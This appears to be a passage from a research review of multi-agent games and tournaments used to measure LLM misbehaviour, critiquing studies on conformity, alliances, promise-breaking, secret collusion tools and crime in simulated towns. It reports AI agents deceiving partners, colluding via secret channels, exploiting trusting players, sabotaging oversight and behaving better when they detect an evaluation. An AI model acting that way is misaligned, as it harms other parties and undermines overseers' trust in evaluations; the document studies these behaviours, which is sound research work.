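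The format of the moves could trigger misaligned behaviour. After training on insecure code, agents that submit moves as Python code might misbehave more than agents that submit them as plain sentences. Playing the same matches in both formats would test this.

An entrant may also misbehave in ways the researchers aren't measuring. Wang and colleagues describe a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A model may also behave better if it detects signs of an evaluation, and a tournament looks a lot like one. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model about an evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act well, though they had little data and tested only two models.

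### From one model to a group

Even an accurate rate of misaligned behaviour for single models is not enough to predict the rate for teams, because agents can influence each other. Suppose five agents vote on whether to break a rule, and each would vote to break it 30% of the time when asked alone. If they vote independently, a majority votes to break the rule about 16% of the time. If everyone copies the first speaker, this rises to 30%.

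Experiments with groups of identical models show that interaction can reverse a preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 agents tried to agree on one of two words. Over 1,000 repeated games, some groups usually settled on the word their members had initially preferred less. "Misalignment" in the title refers to this gap between individual and group preferences, which need not be harmful.

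The initial split of opinions can matter too. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents see everyone else's opinion before stating their own. When they started evenly split, the agents consistently moved towards one side of a debate about gender, but an initial majority for the other side could override this preference.

Adding agents instructed to behave well does not always improve a group's behaviour. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations in which the researchers varied the number of these agents. A larger share improved group behaviour in English and made it worse in Japanese, although the Japanese result appeared only with Llama. Harmful behaviour may also spread during play, according to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), which assessed models' traits before and after they played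 three-player social dilemmas.

The agents in these group experiments were copies of a few models, often with different instructions, so the results don't show how agents from separate training runs would influence one another. If 10% of runs produce a misaligned agent, a team of five from separate runs has a 41% chance of including at least one. A team of five copies from one run has a 10% chance, but in that case all five would be misaligned. Researchers could use a tournament to compare the two kinds of team, and could test each agent alone before and after its matches to see whether its behaviour had changed.

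## Open leagues and tournaments of released models

Researchers who can't afford to train dozens of agents can rent language models from several developers or invite the public to submit policies. The language models are far more capable than most of the agents in the experiments above, and they can bargain, promise and lie in plain English. The main drawback is that each model usually comes from a single training run.

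### Alliances and juries

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), 49 models played 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models start each game under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player talks privately with another player of its choice, makes a public pitch and votes to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player that survives by betraying others may lose the final vote.

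The ranking extends the Bradley–Terry model to games with more than two players. If model *i* has skill *λᵢ*, it wins with probability *λᵢ* divided by the sum of all seven players' skills. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six opponents, each with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 should win about 48% of games (5.64 / 11.64). It won 68 of the 152 games it played.

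In the final votes, when the two finalists came from different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer (interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic figure is not clearly different from zero. Since names were hidden, the models may have favoured a familiar style of argument, or similar models may have formed alliances earlier in the game. Having another model rewrite all the final pitches in one style would help separate these explanations.

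Murphy acknowledges that this preference conflicts with the ranking model, which assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so votes from other OpenAI models on the juries may have raised their ratings. This would not easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over the other OpenAI models, which had the same advantage.

One published game shows why such behaviour is hard to judge. In the third round, a player accused two rivals of secretly coordinating because they used nearly identical phrases. One of the rivals had openly said that they had agreed on a voting rule. Both voted against the accuser, which was eliminated with three of the five votes, and both reached the final. Alliances are part of the game, so the pair's behaviour doesn't meet the criterion for misaligned behaviour set out at the start, even though it looks sinister.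 The models also had nothing at stake beyond the game.

### A prisoner's dilemma between teams

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry between teams makes agents more cooperative. Each tournament had six players, all copies of one model. The prompt gave the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments but called the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the players. Players could leave a match early, and each had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament.

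The researchers ran five tournaments per model in each of three formats. In the first, everyone played everyone for personal points. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, the players were on teams but also played their teammates.

| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
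| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The table shows how often the players cooperated. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third format, which may be partly because six of its 15 matches are between teammates. A player that always cooperates with teammates and always defects against rivals would cooperate 40% of the time if all matches were equally long. Tonini and Galke found that most of the increase in cooperation came from matches between teammates.

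First moves are harder to explain this way, because the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team until the second round. Yet Phi-4 cooperated on 43% of first moves in the third format, compared with 29% in the first. Two other things had changed between these formats. The instructions went from seeking the highest personal score to seeking the highest group and personal score, and two of a player's five possible opponents were now teammates, which made it more sensible to cooperate with an unidentified opponent. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of rivalry.

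The published interval for Phi-4's 43% is 35% to 51%, which matches what 150 independent moves would give. But the moves came from only five tournaments, and the players carried their plans from one match to the next, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### Honest in one game, deceptive in another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether models keep non-binding promises. In each run, five agents played ten rounds of a game. Every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose its real action. The researchers used six games and three models, and ran each of the 126 combinations of game and group 20 times.

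The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. When all five agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, they never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. They broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in Weakest Link and 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where the group splits a restaurant bill and each player is tempted to order the expensive meal. A tournament with only one game could therefore have made either model look much more or less honest, depending on the game.

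The number of rounds also mattered, because a single-round test would have missed the drop in Claude Opus 4.6's lying after the first round. In the Diner's Dilemma, the model went against all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds.

Breaking a promise doesn't always harm the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. All five Llama agents earned 2.99 per round, almost the maximum for full cooperation. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements at nearly the same rate, but it harmed the other players by usually ordering the expensive meal, and its groups earned 2.00.

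Mixing models revealed a weakness that did not show in groups of identical agents. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would order it too, but they ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The GPT and Claude agents exploited a partner only when it trusted them, as did the greedy negotiators that looked harmless in self-play.

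### Does the test create the premeditation?

In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken promises were already described in the agents' private plans. Shi and colleagues call these premeditated, but their procedure may encourage such plans. In the first prompt, each agent must state what action it intends to take and, separately, what it will say in public, which could lead it to consider making the two different. The agent then sees its plan again before it makes its announcement and before it acts, which makes the plan easier to follow.

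The procedure doesn't always have this effect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's private plans predicted only 4.5% of its broken promises.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran a resource-gathering simulation in which agents, all running GPT-5.4, could talk freely and received no prompts about deception or strategy. The agents deceived one another even in groups with aligned goals, where 28.65% of messages were deceptive. Impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by more than four to one in those groups, and the ratio was almost exactly reversed in competitive groups.

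Asking for a plan is therefore not the only cause of premeditation, but premeditation took a different form here. Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to withhold information instead of lying. A study that checks only messages would miss this, but one using Casey and colleagues' broad definition, which includes withholding, could catch it.

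The two experiments used different models and games, so comparing them can't show how much premeditation the planning prompt adds. A direct test would be to run the same model in the same games with and without the private plan, and compare how often it breaks its promises.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models tools for cheating with a partner. One tool let two players exchange secret messages, and the other gave both players secret strategic hints. In the standard offer, the researchers told agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if its chosen partner also accepted.

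Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

The wording of the offer strongly affected acceptance. When the offer still described private, exclusive access but no longer called the tool unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the secret channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. Raising ethical concerns reduced acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models, but three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half of the offers.

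Models can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with fairness. When the standard offer described equally useful tools as available to everyone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted them every time.

Some models may have accepted because the offer appeared to come from the game's designer, which could make the tool seem like a permitted move. When the researchers removed this detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret channel fell from 100% to 52%, but eight of the ten models that had accepted the channel still did so at least 96% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points also affected some models. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

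Four small open models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, claim that they match a target card, and risk elimination if someone challenges a false claim. After two players gained the secret channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their 1,869 secret messages included a promise not to challenge each other. These promises are better evidence of emergent collusion than the collusion in the games with hints, because the hints explicitly told players not to challenge their partner.

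The gameplay tests used three random seeds, but these seeds controlled only the games. The researchers did no additional training.

### Measuring an entrant by its effect on teammates

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a public league meant to measure how good a teammate an agent is. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, a team of agents gathers resources and competes with automated opponents for territory, and the whole team receives one score. The agents take on different roles that depend on one another, and they can communicate only by moving and displaying simple symbols.

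A shared score doesn't show which agent deserves the credit, so the league repeatedly draws random teams from a pool of submitted policies. Softmax's *CoGames*, the documentation for the game software, defines an entrant's "Value Over Replacement Policy" as

average score of teams with the entrant − average score of teams made up only of other policies in the pool.

If teams without the entrant average 50 points and teams with it average 56, the entrant's value is +6. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because, over many games, no entrant systematically gets better teammates than another.

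However, an entrant could also average +6 if it raises the score by 20 points with half of its possible teammates and lowers it by 8 with the other half. The average also depends on the pool. Policies that score above a threshold move from a qualifying pool to a competition pool, where an entrant that improved weak teams may make strong ones worse.

Rating each agent with a single value can miss how well agents work together. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) trained 12 teams of three with the same algorithm and settings, then tested all 7,140 possible trios of the 36 agents. A statistical model that gave each agent one value failed to pick good teams. A model that also gave each pair a value picked teams that achieved more than about 95% of the possible performance. A league looking for sabotage should therefore publish results for pairs of teammates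 as well as individual values.

Softmax does not appear to have published an analysis of how agents behaved in Cogs vs Clips. The software's download page, *cogames* (2026), says the package has been retired in favour of its successor, Coworld. Softmax now hosts public leagues in many games.

One of these, Softmax's *Ledger*, is closer to a study of misconduct. Eight players each meet every other player twice in games about cooperation, trust and dividing money. Fair play pays 6 coins, and exploiting a partner pays 10 to 12. A player's score is the median of its 14 payoffs, which limits collusion by small groups. A player that exploits three willing accomplices twice each, and earns 6 in its other eight meetings, still scores 6. With four accomplices, it scores at least 10. The league also flags pairs that pay each other unusually well, but doesn't change their scores.

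Around the league's 359th round, all seven entrants had the same rating of 1,000. This tie could result from every entrant playing fairly or from every entrant playing equally badly. Each entrant is a prompt that tells Claude how to play, so the league compares instructions rather than separately trained agents.

### How often did each world run?

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days, where they must earn energy to survive and can vote on laws. The rules prohibit theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software allows agents to break them. Four worlds each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four. The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

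| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Press reports treated these histories as evidence of what each model is like. Fortune (2026) contrasted Claude's stable, crime-free democracy with Grok's extinction. In *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais listed the outcomes "model by model" without mentioning how many times each world had been run.

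Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each world "several times" and present one representative run of each. The numbers varied between runs, but the broad outcome for each world was consistent. This is evidence of a difference between the models in this town, but its strength depends on the number of runs, which they don't give. If Grok's world collapsed in three out of three runs, the 95% lower bound on its chance of collapsing is 37%. If it collapsed in ten out of ten, the bound is 74%. The ten agents in a world don't count as ten independent runs, because they react to one another.

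Even within one world, copies of the same model behaved very differently. Three agents in the mixed world ran on Gemini. Two of them committed 114 and 102 crimes, and the third committed three. Akkil and colleagues conclude that crime rates follow the underlying model, but an agent's role and experiences evidently matter a lot too. (These figures come from the paper's breakdown by agent, which adds up to 237 crimes for the mixed world instead of the company's 352.)

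The claim that Claude agents picked up bad habits from others has even less support. They committed no crimes in their own world and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three. It would take more runs of the mixed world to show that the crimes were a response to the other models.

The crime count also left out other misconduct. Claude's world had the most confirmed cases of deception, with 18, mostly agents asking for help by falsely claiming to have no credits. Grok's world had four, but it lasted only about four days, so their daily rates were similar.

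The researchers confirmed these cases by comparing what agents said with the simulation's records. A language model had flagged 28 deceptive acts in the mixed world, but only 12 were confirmed. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of another agent's crime. The same error could occur in any tournament that uses a language model to search its logs.

### One training run per model

All these studies repeat games, offers or simulations, but none repeats the training of the models. A model's measured behaviour can be written as

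measured rate = recipe average + effect of this training run + sampling error.

Playing more games reduces only the sampling error. Because each training recipe has only one run, researchers can't tell how much of the remaining variation comes from the recipe and how much from the particular training run.

The secret-tools experiment shows how large the gap can be. Llama 3 8B accepted the secret channel all 500 times it was offered, so with 95% confidence it would accept at least 99.4% of such offers. But it is one model from one training run, so with the same confidence we can say only that at least 5% of training runs under the same recipe would produce a model that accepts so readily.

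If a developer had released only one of the 20 models from the honesty experiment by Feng and colleagues, outside researchers could have measured that model's honesty very precisely and still been badly wrong about how the training recipe affects honesty.

Adding more released models doesn't solve this. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may differ because OpenAI changed the recipe, because of chance in training, or both. They may also share data or earlier stages of training, so they are not independent samples. Developers may discard versions that behave badly in testing, in which case the released model isn't a random sample of what its recipe produces.

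This limit matters much less to someone deciding whether to use a particular model. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's tendency to trust false announcements is a problem for its users even if retraining would have removed it.

Released models also allow some tests that small trained agents don't. Casey and colleagues point out that Melting Pot has no channel for messages. Its agents therefore can't make a promise in words and break it. Models from different developers provide more varied opponents than repeated runs of one training recipe, and only such a mixture revealed how easily Llama could be exploited. Public logs let others look for behaviour that the organisers didn't consider. Murphy released the logs of all 999 games, and *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes an arena that records complete games in four social and strategic settings.

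An open league could also help fill the gap in training runs. A research group could train 20 policies with the same recipe but different seeds, submit each under a separate name, and see how much their behaviour varies against the same pool of opponents.
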